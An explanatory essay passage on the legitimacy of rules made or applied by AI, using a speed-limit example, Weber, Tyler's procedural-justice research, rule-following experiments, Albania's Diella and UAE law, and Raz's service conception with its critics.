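# Would people accept rules made by a machine? Legitimacy, compliance and resistance

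## What does it mean for a machine to set the rules?

Algorithmic governance is the use of software, including artificial intelligence (AI), to make, apply or enforce rules that bind people. Welfare offices use software to check claims, tax authorities use it to pick out suspicious returns, and police forces, schools and employers use it for other purposes. Nearly all of these systems work under rules that people wrote. Some governments now want AI to help write the rules, and some people would let it choose them. Whether the public would tolerate this depends a good deal on the software's role, which can vary widely.

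A machine that sets the rules can be simple. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" (*Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector*, 2026). A speed camera that only compares a reading with a threshold doesn't meet that definition, yet it can lead to a driver being fined and eventually losing their licence. The machine's power may matter more to the driver than how it works.

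### Five roles and one speed limit

Making a rule means deciding what it is, applying it means deciding how it bears on a case, and enforcing it means making people follow it. A machine may do any one of these without the others, or it may only help the officials who make the rule.

Suppose software analyzes a road's crash records and traffic counts and recommends a speed limit of 30 miles per hour. The machine is advising, because an engineer at the council reads the recommendation and is free to reject it. Drivers have no duty to follow the recommendation, and most will never hear of it.

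The council adopts the limit. A camera clocks a car at 41, and software reads the number plate and issues a fine without a clerk looking at the file. The machine is now applying the rule, because it has determined that this particular driver broke it. A fine also deters speeding, so applying the rule overlaps with enforcing it, but the driver could still choose to drive at 41 and pay the fine.

Software inside the car can remove the driver's freedom to speed. If the car detects the limit and cuts its own power at 30, the machine is enforcing the rule in the strongest sense, and there is no offence to punish.

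Drafting comes earlier, before the rule exists. A language model (a program that generates text) might write a bylaw that lowers the speed limit near schools, including its definitions and exemptions. Councillors then debate it, perhaps amend it, and vote, so the law is theirs. The first draft can still shape that law, because exemptions that nobody thinks to discuss stay as written, and a busy council can pass forty pages that no member has read closely.

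In the last version, the software itself sets a new limit every hour based on the weather, the traffic and the risk of a crash. Drivers must obey it as soon as it appears on the sign, without anyone having voted on it. Variable limits on some motorways already work roughly like this, though people fixed the range and the purposes beforehand. Software that decided whether the road should serve speed, safety or the peace of the people who live beside it would be closer to what people usually mean by rule by machine than software that only picks a number between 40 and 70.

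### Authority, legitimacy and obedience

A driver can take several attitudes to any of these limits, which people don't distinguish in everyday speech. Philosophers begin with authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates theoretical authority, which gives others a reason to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them a reason to act. A doctor has theoretical authority over a diagnosis. The advising machine has at most theoretical authority, while a limit with the force of law is supposed to have practical authority. In the encyclopedia's own example, a political authority that enacts a speed limit of 55 miles per hour puts drivers under a duty to keep to it and a further duty not to interfere with its enforcement.

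Most theorists add that this duty does not depend on the content of the rule. Drivers should keep to 55 because the right body chose it in the right form, even if 60 would have done just as well. The hourly limit relies on this idea more than any of the other versions, because a driver who sees 47 on the sign cannot work out why it is not 52, and an hour later it may be 52. The duty to obey then depends on whether the source of the number is entitled to set it.

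Normative legitimacy is an authority's actual moral right to rule, whatever people believe about it. Perceived legitimacy is the belief of the governed that an authority is entitled to rule and that they ought to obey it. A government that strips an unpopular minority of its rights may be widely seen as legitimate without having a moral right to rule. A fairly elected government has the opposite problem if half the country thinks it stole the vote. Scholars outside political philosophy often use "legitimate authority" for what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls de facto authority, meaning a state that keeps order and whose rules people generally obey because enough of them think it has the right to rule. A poll can show that most people consider a ruler legitimate, but it cannot settle whether they are correct. Whether a machine could have a right to rule at all is a separate question.

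Compliance is behaviour that fits a rule for any reason, including fear, habit or the lack of an alternative. Acceptance is a favourable judgement of a rule or ruler, usually measured by survey. Either often occurs without the other. People resent a tax but pay it because their employer deducts it from their wages, while a king's subjects may love him and still smuggle goods to avoid his customs duties. Acceptance also doesn't always include a belief that the ruler is legitimate. A resident may welcome the camera outside her house but think the private firm running it has no right to fine anyone.

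States mostly settle for compliance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the state "is rightly satisfied by conformity with its directives" and does not require any particular motive. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff used obedience in a stricter sense, to mean doing what someone commands *because* that person commands it. The car that cuts out at 30 makes its driver comply perfectly without obeying in this sense, so the driver's record is no evidence of what the driver thinks of the limit.

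Resistance is any attempt to avoid, alter or overturn a rule. With a speed camera, it includes braking for the camera and speeding up after it, appealing against the fine, marching on the town hall, and sawing the camera off its pole. People can resist a rule while accepting the authority behind it. Someone who appeals through the council's own procedure is, if anything, acknowledging the council's right to issue fines. People can also comply and resist at the same time, for example by paying the fine on time while campaigning for years to have the camera removed.

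Political scientists also sort legitimacy by where it comes from. Input legitimacy comes from having a say, as when residents elect the councillors who set a limit of 30 or speak at the hearing. Throughput legitimacy comes from a fair and open process, so it matters whether the council published its crash data, treated all drivers alike and answered appeals. Output legitimacy comes from good results, which on a road means fewer deaths and tolerable journeys. The case for machine rule rests mainly on output. A machine that reset the limit every hour could save lives and keep traffic moving, but give drivers no say and no explanation they could follow. Much of the dispute is over whether good results can make up for that. The OECD found that people were more likely to believe that government AI will improve services than that it will be fair or transparent.

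### What governments had handed over by late 2026

Most government uses of AI are more modest than any of this. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* examined 200 uses across 11 functions of government, from tax administration to the courts. The most common aim, in 57% of them, was to automate, streamline or tailor processes and services. *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*, a chapter of that review, sorted the uses by activity. Public services were the most common, closely followed by internal operations. Oversight and help with policymaking were less common, and the policymaking tools were mostly advisory, used to summarise evidence and public comments or to run forecasts and simulations. When it released the review, the OECD (2025) noted that many of the initiatives had not got beyond the pilot phase.

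The analysts found their 200 cases through desk research, meetings with officials and existing collections, and they warn that the results do not generalise to government AI as a whole. Officials also suggested to the OECD that older and narrower systems have become so ordinary that nobody thinks to report them, perhaps especially in tax administration. If that is right, the review undercounts machines that apply rules. The review also counts projects rather than people affected, so a small chatbot trial and a national tax system each count once.

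The most common uses also vary by region. In a separate database of about 700 public-sector systems in Latin America and the Caribbean, the largest category is "enforcement". That broad label covers registration, image recognition, support for inspections and attempts to predict where breaches will occur. Much of this helps human enforcers do their work rather than making breaches impossible, as a car that cannot exceed the speed limit would.

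Albania went furthest in how it described a machine's role. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, until then a digital assistant on the government's online services portal, as a minister. Rama spoke of gradually transferring public procurement decisions to Diella to eliminate opportunities for bribery, according to IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*. Even if fully carried out, the plan would mainly have had Diella apply tender rules to bids, and it did not involve Diella writing Albania's laws.

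Albania's constitution requires every member of the cabinet to be a natural person, and the presidential decree made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister", as DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported. In the video Rama showed to parliament, the avatar said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." A month after the launch, DW found no evidence that the system had a real decision-making role; on the portal it was still an avatar giving simple answers.

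Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to annul the parts of the decrees concerning Diella. The court rejected the request on October 8, 2026, because the provisions laid down no general rule that it could review and the applicants lacked standing to bring a dispute between branches of the state. The ruling was only a limited victory for the idea of a machine minister, because the judges also held that the use of AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, responsibilities or accountability, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). The court's full reasoning, published on November 9, describes Diella as an AI platform and neither an official nor a constitutional body, as JavaNews' *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026) reported. The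 decrees therefore stand, and the prime minister is the person responsible.

Rama's own description has moved in the same direction. At the United Nations in September 2026, he called Diella an AI "instrument" created to make services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). Diella had also been promised as a way to fight corruption, but on the project's first anniversary, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that investigators were looking into the agency that built it over an alleged scheme to rig tenders.

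The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has come closer to using AI to make law. In April 2025 its government announced a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to "regularly suggest updates" to the law and to issue legislation up to 70% faster, according to Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea*. A later government white paper put coherence and clarity ahead of "faster law" and provided for human oversight, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. On November 20, 2026, the cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, said the government was still working to develop the system, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). In September 2026 the cabinet had approved an adviser made up of 32 AI assistants that analyse policies and legislation, estimate their effects and make recommendations to ministers, according to Al Amir's *Mohammed bin Rashid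 unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (2026).

In December, Al Amir (2026), in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*, described a new federal decree-law that sets a fairly clear boundary on what a machine may decide. Federal bodies may use AI to carry out their functions and make decisions without first amending each separate law. AI may analyse and recommend, but it may not exercise discretionary powers, meaning those where the law leaves the official a choice. Using AI does not transfer or delegate a body's powers, and the competent authority stays responsible. People must be told of any substantive part AI played in preparing a decision with legal consequences for them, and they keep their rights to object and to seek review. On a natural reading, the law lets a machine apply a clear-cut rule to a case but not choose the rule.

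American agencies have also begun to use AI in rulemaking, the process of writing binding regulations under powers granted by Congress. A US agency generally has to explain a rule and defend the explanation in court. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported in July that critics fear AI will make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn actions associated with the technology, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). So far these are warnings rather than a line of court rulings, but they do show that the legal burden falls on the agency, which can hardly defend a rule in court by pointing to its software.

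No machine in these three countries has the power to decide what the law is. Full machine rule-making is still rare, and where something like it exists, as with the variable speed limit, people have usually fixed its purpose and bounds. Most of the evidence on how people respond therefore comes from lesser roles, in which machines give advice, issue fines or set work schedules, or from surveys in which people imagine a machine making the rules. This evidence does not carry over easily to actual rule-making by machines. A driver who pays the camera's fine without complaint may be deferring to the elected council that chose the limit of 30, and the payment alone does not show whether the same driver would defer to software that had chosen it.

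## Why do people obey any authority?

A driver who pays a speed camera fine may respect the council, fear a larger fine, pay out of habit or assume that everyone else pays. Social scientists have built theories of obedience around each of these motives. Some would probably persist if software set the speed limit and others might not, so it matters which motives account for most obedience.

### Tradition, charisma and law

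The German sociologist Max Weber argued in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922) that custom, affection and self-interest are not enough to hold a system of rule together, and that rulers also cultivate a belief that they are entitled to rule. He sorted authority into three types according to the grounds for that belief. He was writing only about perceived legitimacy.

Traditional authority rests on custom, and subjects owe personal loyalty to whoever holds the customary position, such as a chief. Charismatic authority rests on devotion to an individual whom followers regard as exceptional, such as a prophet or a war hero. Legal authority rests on a belief that the rules are lawful and that certain people have the right to issue orders under them. People obey a tax inspector because of the inspector's office, and only in matters of tax. Weber expected real governments to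 mix the types.

Tradition is the hardest of these for a machine to acquire, since no AI system is old enough to have one. Machines can still become customary. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) notes that traffic lights replaced policemen at junctions long ago. Hardly anyone now questions their authority to stop cars. But people obey traffic lights out of habit, without the personal loyalty that Weber's traditional ruler commands.

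Weber's test for charisma is how followers regard the leader, so people who came to see an AI as superhumanly wise could give it something like charismatic authority. That authority would be precarious, because charismatic leaders have to keep proving themselves. Weber's example is the Chinese emperor, who had to do public penance for floods and droughts and might have to abdicate. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) similarly argues that one well-publicised failure could destroy trust in AI, whereas an older institution might survive by reforming itself or changing its leader. That goes further than Weber, who thought charismatic leaders lose their following only after failing for some time.

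*Will Power Return to the Clouds?* (2025) adds its own type, "rational-technical authority", for systems that people trust because of their computational precision. Engel similarly describes Weber's rational ground for legitimacy as government that solves real social problems, though Weber's own definition is narrower and mentions only legality. If solving problems is enough, software that cut road deaths would earn legitimacy by doing so, but if legality is required, it would have none until the law put it in charge.

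The law could perhaps give a machine authority. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) argues that who counts as a legal authority depends entirely on each legal system's rules for conferring power. That argument does not exclude machines, although the Albanian ruling on Diella counts against giving them authority.

Software also fits much of Weber's picture of an official. The officials in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* have a fixed sphere of competence, apply general rules to particular cases and work under a superior to whom people can appeal. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) treats government AI as a continuation of bureaucracy. On its account, the system has no moral status of its own and gets its legitimacy from the humans responsible for it, in a chain that leads up to elected representatives. According to *Regulating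 for AI Legitimacy* (2026), this arrangement fails, and people face "governance by no one", when they can find no reasons for a decision, no identifiable author and nobody who will reconsider it.

### Fair treatment

Weber described what people might believe about their rulers, but he did not measure whether those beliefs change how they behave. The American psychologist Tom Tyler tried to do so in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone in 1984 and interviewed a random 804 of them again a year later. Respondents reported how far they complied with the law, what they thought of the police and courts, and any dealings they had had with either. Interviewing the same people twice let Tyler check whether those who changed their opinion of the authorities also changed their behaviour.

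Tyler found in *Obeying the Law in America* that people who considered the authorities legitimate were more likely to report obeying the law, even after he accounted for how likely they thought they were to be caught. Personal morality was the strongest influence, followed by legitimacy and then the perceived risk of punishment.

Tyler traces legitimacy largely to procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how an authority makes decisions. Four elements usually matter most: voice, neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives. Voice is the chance to explain one's side before the authority decides. Neutrality means deciding on the facts and applying the rules consistently, without bias. Respect means treating people with dignity and acknowledging their rights. The authority's motives seem trustworthy when people sense that it has considered their needs and been honest with them. According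 to Tyler, each element typically matters more than whether the decision is favourable.

Tyler illustrates this with a traffic court in Chicago, where judges commonly dismissed minor cases if the driver turned up in person, reasoning that the trip was punishment enough. The drivers left with no fine and no record, but he consistently found them angry because they had wanted to present their evidence and hear a ruling on it.

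An experiment by Engel and two colleagues suggests that people may want a say for a less high-minded reason, to get the outcome they prefer. Participants earned money at a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30% of it as a tax to one of ten organisations. A random draw picked the recipient by default, but participants could pay for a system that gave them some influence over the choice. The more influence a system offered, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid the tax. Most also correctly expected to find the other participants' choices acceptable. Engel concludes that they wanted a say mainly to send the money where they wanted. The Chicago drivers, however, already had the outcome they wanted. Perhaps people care more about a hearing when someone has accused them of something than when they are choosing a charity.

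Critics have questioned the evidence for Tyler's theory since the book came out. Hamilton (1991), in *Understanding Legal Compliance*, called the repeated interviews the study's great strength but thought the results based on them most needed replication. Only 291 people in the second round had had serious dealings with the police or courts, and other causal models might have fitted the data just as well. Hamilton also doubted that fair procedures could keep a population loyal through real hardship, since revolutionaries tend to complain about who gets what.

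The larger problem is that much of the later evidence is correlational too. People who think the police are fair also tend to obey the law, but lawbreakers often have a motive to call the police unfair, so the causation could run the other way. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, reviewed the newer studies and still found little evidence that making the police fairer raises their legitimacy and thereby makes people more law-abiding. They add that opinions of the police come from a lifetime of family, community and historical influences, which one courteous traffic stop is unlikely to undo. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* comes to much the same conclusion about three decades of research.

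Tyler largely conceded in 2017 that experiments were scarce, and the argument narrowed to how plainly researchers should tell policymakers this. He does cite some evidence in which the fair treatment came first. In a 1997 study by Paternoster and colleagues, people who felt that the police had treated them fairly were more likely to obey the law over the next six months, mostly with no officer present. Tyler, Goff and MacCoun also argue in *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States* (2015) that legitimacy predicts compliance at least as well as fear of punishment does. That is a fair point against deterrence, but it does not show that legitimacy causes compliance.

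A randomized trial has since tested part of the chain. Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, picked 120 high-crime street segments in Tucson, Cambridge and Houston and randomly assigned half to officers who had taken a five-day course in procedural justice. The trained officers treated people more fairly and made many fewer arrests, and crime on their streets fell by 14% relative to the others. Residents of their streets were less likely than residents of the other streets to think that the police harassed people or used unnecessary force, but the two groups' views of police legitimacy did not differ significantly.

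This result is awkward for Tyler's theory because fairer policing seems to have reduced crime without the rise in legitimacy that was supposed to explain the reduction. The survey may have been too small to detect a change. It averaged about seven households a street, and the pandemic cut the final round in Houston to 109 people. Residents also still saw many untrained officers, because the trained ones accounted for only about half to three-fifths of police time on their streets.

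### Fear, habit and having no choice

Since the 1970s, American police forces have mostly assumed that people obey because they expect punishment if they don't. Tyler, Goff and MacCoun accept that people who think they are likely to be caught commit fewer crimes, but the deterrent effect is usually small and depends more on the certainty of punishment than on its severity. In MacCoun's earlier review of research on drug use, the perceived chance of being caught and punished explained only about 5% of the variation between people.

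Tyler and colleagues attribute much of deterrence's weakness to the cost of monitoring, because authorities can rarely watch enough people, enough of the time, to make the risk of being caught feel real. Engel expects language models to make audits so much cheaper that enforcement becomes nearly perfect wherever people's activity leaves digital traces. If that happens, deterrence's poor record under human police may not predict how well it would work when software enforces the rules.

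Weber used the term "discipline" for the likelihood that people will obey a command promptly and automatically out of habit, without fear or conviction. He also recognised that people may submit because they are helpless and have no acceptable alternative. He wrote that some rulers are secure enough to drop even the pretence of legitimacy.

Even those rulers need their guards and officials to cooperate, and Weber thought the staff's reasons for obeying still shaped the regime. Software that detects offences and collects fines needs far fewer such people, so fewer could refuse to carry out its orders. A machine authority could therefore function with less belief in its legitimacy than any of the governments Weber studied.

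Habit and helplessness are hard to study in the field because they leave the same record as loyalty.

### Obeying a pointless rule

One way to study why people obey is to remove the usual motives and see who still does. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports a series of experiments that did this with 14,034 people, most of them American online workers. It organises the motives in a framework called CRISP, written as C = f(R, I, S, P).

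C stands for conformity with the rule, and the other letters stand for what it depends on. R is intrinsic respect for rules, meaning a willingness to follow a rule whatever other people do or think and whatever it costs. I is extrinsic incentives, such as fines, rewards and the cost of complying. S is social expectations, meaning beliefs about how many other people follow the rule and how many disapprove of breaking it. P is social preferences, or concern for the people whom a violation would hurt. The framework does not specify the form of the function f or the weight of each motive. It is useful because an experimenter can remove some of these motives.

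In the basic task, participants moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then on to a finishing line. They started with a dollar and lost some of it every second. They read in the instructions that they would earn most by going as fast as possible, and that the rule was to wait for green. Waiting cost them more than half their money. They acted alone and anonymously, nobody punished violations, and jumping the light hurt no one. Their only motives to wait were therefore respect for rules and social expectations.

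Seventy percent of participants waited. The share fell to 58% when participants first answered questions to check that they understood what waiting would cost. It was 60% in a version with no traffic light, where the rule was to stay in a grey area until a cross disappeared. The drop from 70% suggests that some people follow a rule by default until something prompts them to think about the cost. This is roughly what Weber meant by habituation, though inattention could explain part of the drop.

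To separate the two remaining motives, the researchers asked a new group whether they would wait, depending on how many others did. Twenty percent would wait however few others did, 34% would never wait, and 31% would wait only if enough others did. The other 15% gave answers with no consistent direction. Average compliance rose from about 29% when hardly anyone else followed the rule to 56% when nearly everyone did. From these answers, a replication and similar questions about disapproval, Gächter and colleagues estimate that about 23% of people follow the rule unconditionally and about 30% conditionally.

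The unconditional followers come close to acting on the duty that philosophers attach to authority, which is to obey a rule whatever its content. They followed a rule with almost no content, which was to wait for a cross to disappear.

Seeing other people break the rule also lowered compliance. In a further experiment, participants did the task twice, and the second time some of them could see how up to six earlier participants had behaved. Among those who saw nobody, 77% waited. Seeing a single rule-breaker in a group of two or more lowered compliance by about eight percentage points. Seeing only rule-followers raised it slightly, though the increase could have been due to chance. When all six had broken the rule, 55% still waited. People who had seen more violations were also somewhat more likely to break the rule later, when they were alone again.

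The last experiment added the missing motives one at a time. Compliance was 55% at baseline and rose to 61% when jumping the light also cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross. Adding a 10% chance of losing all one's earnings for a violation made almost no difference (62%), but raising the chance to 90% increased compliance to 78%. That fits the finding that the certainty of punishment is what deters people. Even then, about 6% said they would break the rule whatever others did, perhaps out of defiance. Reactance is the psychological term for the urge to restore a freedom that one feels has been taken away.

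The stakes were well under a dollar, and people may be much less willing to follow a rule that would take away their home or benefits. The participants also knew that researchers had set the rule. Gächter and colleagues accept this, and say they wanted to study the influence of a stated demand. Their results show how far people will go along with a pointless rule set by humans they have no particular reason to distrust.

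### What the theories predict for a machine

If Tyler is right, a machine that applies rules should do well on neutrality. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a legal dispute that other researchers had put to 61 US federal judges, varying which party seemed more sympathetic. The model reached the legally correct result every time, significantly more often than the judges did. Tyler's theory is about perceived fairness, so this consistency would help only if the public noticed it.

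It is harder to claim that a machine is neutral when it writes the rules. Engel and colleagues gave four language models three life-and-death dilemmas. In two of the dilemmas, Claude was very hesitant to sacrifice one person to save five, while the other three models were quite willing. Some models barely changed their answers when told to reason from a different moral theory. A speed limit also trades some people's safety against other people's time, so a council that let a model choose the limit would adopt that model's values, perhaps without knowing what they were.

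Tyler's theory is less encouraging on the other elements. A fully automated fine gives the driver no hearing, and even cancelling the fine automatically might leave the driver as annoyed as the people in the Chicago traffic court. Polite wording could show some respect. Trustworthy motives are harder to show, because a driver can't easily judge whether software cares about anybody's needs and may judge the council or the supplier instead. If Engel's tax experiment is the better guide, though, people would mind having no say much less once they found that the machine usually gave them what they wanted.

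A deterrence theorist would expect drivers to obey any authority that catches nearly everyone who speeds, whether a person or a machine set the limit. Habit also leads people to obey after a while, but it has little effect in the first weeks of a new system, before they have got used to it.

CRISP has no term for who made the rule. People should therefore comply with a machine's rule about as much as with a human's, unless they respect it less or expect others to ignore it. An experiment comparing an AI with a human rule-setter tests this prediction. If people do comply about as much, many drivers under a machine-set speed limit, for example, would be obeying it because it is a rule or because the cars around them had slowed down.

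This kind of compliance could also be fragile. In the traffic-light experiments, one visible violator reduced compliance more than a whole group of rule-followers increased it. If a few drivers race past the sign at 70 on the first morning that software sets the hourly speed limit, they could influence other drivers more than anything the council says about the software.

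## Could a machine have a right to rule?

Drivers may obey a machine's speed limit even if the machine has no right to set it. The right to make rules is called normative legitimacy, and philosophers disagree about whether good judgement is enough to establish it.

### The case for yes

The best argument that a machine could have a right to rule comes from a theory about human authorities. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz defended what he called the service conception, the view that an authority earns its position by helping people do what they already have reason to do. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, calls it the most prominent theory of legitimate authority and finds three clear conditions in it.

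According to the normal justification thesis, an authority is legitimate over a person if she would probably comply better with the reasons that apply to her by accepting its directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to act on those reasons directly. The directives themselves don't count among these reasons, since otherwise any order would justify itself. The reasons are also objective, so a driver has a reason not to hit a cyclist even if she never thinks about cyclists.

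The independence condition limits this to matters on which acting for the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. Most people would accept a few mistakes in order to choose their own spouse, even if software might choose better, but hardly anyone feels that way about choosing their speed on a wet motorway.

Under the dependence thesis, the authority must also reach its directives by trying to weigh the reasons that already apply to its subjects. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, gives the example of an arbitrator, whose ruling is supposed to sum up the considerations on both sides of a dispute. Once the arbitrator has ruled, the parties act on the ruling and stop arguing. Raz called this pre-emption, meaning that a legitimate directive replaces the subject's own weighing of the reasons, whereas advice would only add to it.

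None of this mentions an election or a human being, so the case for a machine is short:

1. An authority that meets these conditions on some matter has a right to rule on it.
2. A machine is the kind of thing that can meet them.
3. On some matters, such as speed limits, a machine would meet them.
4. A machine could therefore have a right to rule on those matters.

The software that resets a speed limit every hour has data on rain, traffic and crashes for miles ahead, which no driver can see from behind the wheel. If deaths fall over several years and journeys take no longer, an ordinary driver does better by following the sign than by trusting her own sense of a safe speed. The argument is harder to make for tax, but it has some force there too, because most people have a reason to pay a fair share towards hospitals and roads, and hardly anyone could work out what that share is.

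The extent of this kind of right varies from person to person, because it depends on how the machine's judgement compares with each subject's own. The software might therefore have authority over most drivers on a road and much less over the engineer who designed it. Raz accepted the same consequence for human governments. *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right* (Himma, 2007) quotes him as writing that even reasonably just states claim more authority than the thesis gives them. A machine with a few narrow powers could therefore have a stronger right to them than a parliament has to some of its own.

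However, setting better rules than a legislature is not quite enough to give a machine a right to rule. If every other car is driving at the council's limit of 50, a driver who keeps to the machine's limit of 35 may cause a crash. Following the machine is better only once most other people follow it too, and in practice that requires the law to put the machine in charge first.

### Whether the machine qualifies

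Raz later added that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani (2021) doubts that anyone can satisfy this requirement, even for ordinary authorities. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that the service conception requires people only to assess an authority's track record, not to understand its reasoning. For a machine, how well they can do this depends a lot on what it regulates. A speed limit leaves a fairly good record, because anyone can count the deaths before and after.

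A tax code is hard to judge by its track record. Suppose a machine raises taxes on inheritance and cuts them on wages, and ten years later the economy has grown but family firms have broken up. Voters will disagree about whether that is a success, and more data won't settle the disagreement. Anyone who claims that the machine sets *better* tax rules is already assuming which results count as better, which is what tax politics is about. A safer claim is that a machine could be better at reaching tax goals that someone else has chosen.

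Kirby finds a deeper problem, that Raz never settled whether a subject must believe that the authority qualifies. If belief is required, the machine has no authority over a driver who doubts that it qualifies, however many lives it saves. Public opinion of rule by machine, which surveys try to measure, would then affect whether the machine has a right to rule as well as whether people think it does, at least where their beliefs are well founded. If belief is not required, the machine could have authority over people who cannot tell it from a bad machine. Kirby argues that Raz needs the belief requirement to show that people under authority still rely on their own judgement, but has to drop it to defend a government that promotes the good of citizens who are mistaken about what is good.

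The problem gets worse as machines become more capable. Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled have roughly similar mental abilities. A system far beyond human ability might let road deaths rise for five years because it forecasts that this will save more lives over thirty. The people it governs would see only the deaths and could not tell a wise sacrifice from a fault. Its track record would therefore stop being evidence of how well it rules in the cases where its advantage over humans was greatest.

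It is also uncertain whether a very able machine would make better decisions than an assembly. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that people who think differently can outperform individual experts by deliberating together. Rost notes that Landemore assumes minds of broadly the same kind, and nobody has shown whether her argument holds against a machine that reasons quite differently.

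The remaining question is whether a machine is the kind of thing that can claim authority. *The Death of the Legal Author* notes that Raz set both material and normative conditions for being able to do so, and it uses "subject" broadly enough to include an AI. Posting a number on a sign is enough to issue a directive. The dependence thesis requires more, because the authority has to try to weigh its subjects' reasons. A program that minimises crashes and gives no weight to anyone's time doesn't do that, even if its speed limits happen to suit most drivers. A language model that considers evidence about safety, delay and noise comes closer, and it would be odd to rule it out only because it may lack a conscious mind, since committees don't have one either.

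The real ruler may also be someone other than the machine. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) suggests that a system itself very likely has power over people if it can substantially affect them, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. The software that sets the hourly speed limit fails this test as long as the council fixes the range and can overrule it. In that case the council rules through the machine, and the question is whether the council has authority. A machine's own right to rule becomes a question only when nobody effectively controls it.

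### Knowing better without being the boss

Himma rejects the first premise, that an authority has a right to rule if it meets the normal justification thesis. He imagines an adviser who is infallible about morality and always tells people to do what it requires. Everyone ought to follow the adviser's directions, but only because each act is already right. If the adviser forbids theft, a thief wrongs the owner but does no further wrong by disobeying the adviser. The duty to obey an authority is supposed to hold regardless of the rule's content, and the adviser's infallibility does not create such a duty.

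Satisfying the thesis also does not give an authority a right to punish. If a child steals from a neighbour, the neighbour may not normally punish the child, but the parents may, because the child owes them obedience. Similarly, a machine that always knew the safest speed would have no right to fine anyone for ignoring it. The thesis also sets no limit on penalties. Himma points out that an authority could satisfy it while executing people for parking in front of fire hydrants, because the thesis concerns only how well the authority judges what people should do.

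A new traffic rule changes how people ought to drive, which looks like a counterexample, but Himma replies that it does so because other drivers rely on the rule. Someone who drives on the wrong side endangers people who expected the opposite, and the rule's source matters only because everyone follows that source. On this view, a driver who does 60 on an empty road where the machine's limit is 47 wrongs nobody, provided there is no risk. But the same is true of a limit that parliament sets, so this part of the argument weakens the case for human lawmakers about as much as the case for machines.

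Himma compares two imaginary countries. The officials of Coercia are infallible and enact exactly what reason requires. They also regard their subjects as an inferior race, never listen to them, and would lose power at once if the subjects could overthrow them. The officials of Consentia are no wiser than anyone else, but voters elect them, can remove them, and get a hearing before important decisions. Under the normal justification thesis, Coercia is legitimate, but the thesis does not settle whether Consentia is. Himma thinks both results are wrong.

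Coercia repels people partly because its officials are racist, which a machine need not be. A Coercia run by software built with good intentions would be less insulting. But its subjects would still have no way to raise a grievance, and Himma holds that a regime without one falls well short of legitimacy, however reliable its judgement. A defender of Raz can answer some of this with the independence condition, which would bar the machine from ruling on people's intimate lives and perhaps on any matter that a people has good reason to decide for itself. If self-government has that much value, though, the machine would lose its authority over most matters.

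Himma also asks why anyone should let a directive replace their judgement when they could give it great weight instead. A patient with a serious illness, for example, can read the research and still usually take the doctor's advice. Raz's answer is based on error rates. Suppose a driver judges correctly whether a given speed is safe 60% of the time, the software does so 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 44% of cases, and the software will be right in about 73% of those. If the driver overrules it in a quarter of the disagreements, chosen at random, she will be right 75% of the time, compared with 80% if she always defers. Overruling improves her accuracy only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she does it.

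Himma concedes something close to this. When the gap in competence is very large, second-guessing can be dangerous, and a person may be justified in deferring completely. He considers such cases unusual among reasonably competent adults, but capable machines could make them common, so his objection to pre-emption is weaker than it was in 2007. His main point survives, because it can be wise to defer to someone who has no right to rule. A patient who would be foolish to second-guess her doctor, for example, is still free to refuse the treatment.

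The philosopher David Estlund called the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". As Rondel explains, Estlund's objection rests on coercion. People who force others to obey owe them a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Reasonable people disagree about which policies are best, and so also about who counts as an expert on them. To accept a machine as ruler, they would have to agree on which machine. The language models that Engel and colleagues tested gave different answers about whether to sacrifice one person to save five, so a country that installed one of them would impose its answer on citizens who reasonably hold the other.

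This argument works better against a machine that sets taxes than against one that sets speed limits within a range that voters have approved, because it is hard to object reasonably to fewer deaths for the same journey time. Estlund thinks that people with systematic prejudices can easily do worse than a coin flip, but he claims that their errors don't entitle whoever would make fewer to rule.

Rondel uses the point against Raz, who justified democracy by its ability to deliver sound decisions. If that were its only justification, parliament would lose its authority once a machine reliably made better ones. Anyone who finds this absurd must think that something other than results gives a parliament its authority.

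### Equality that people can see

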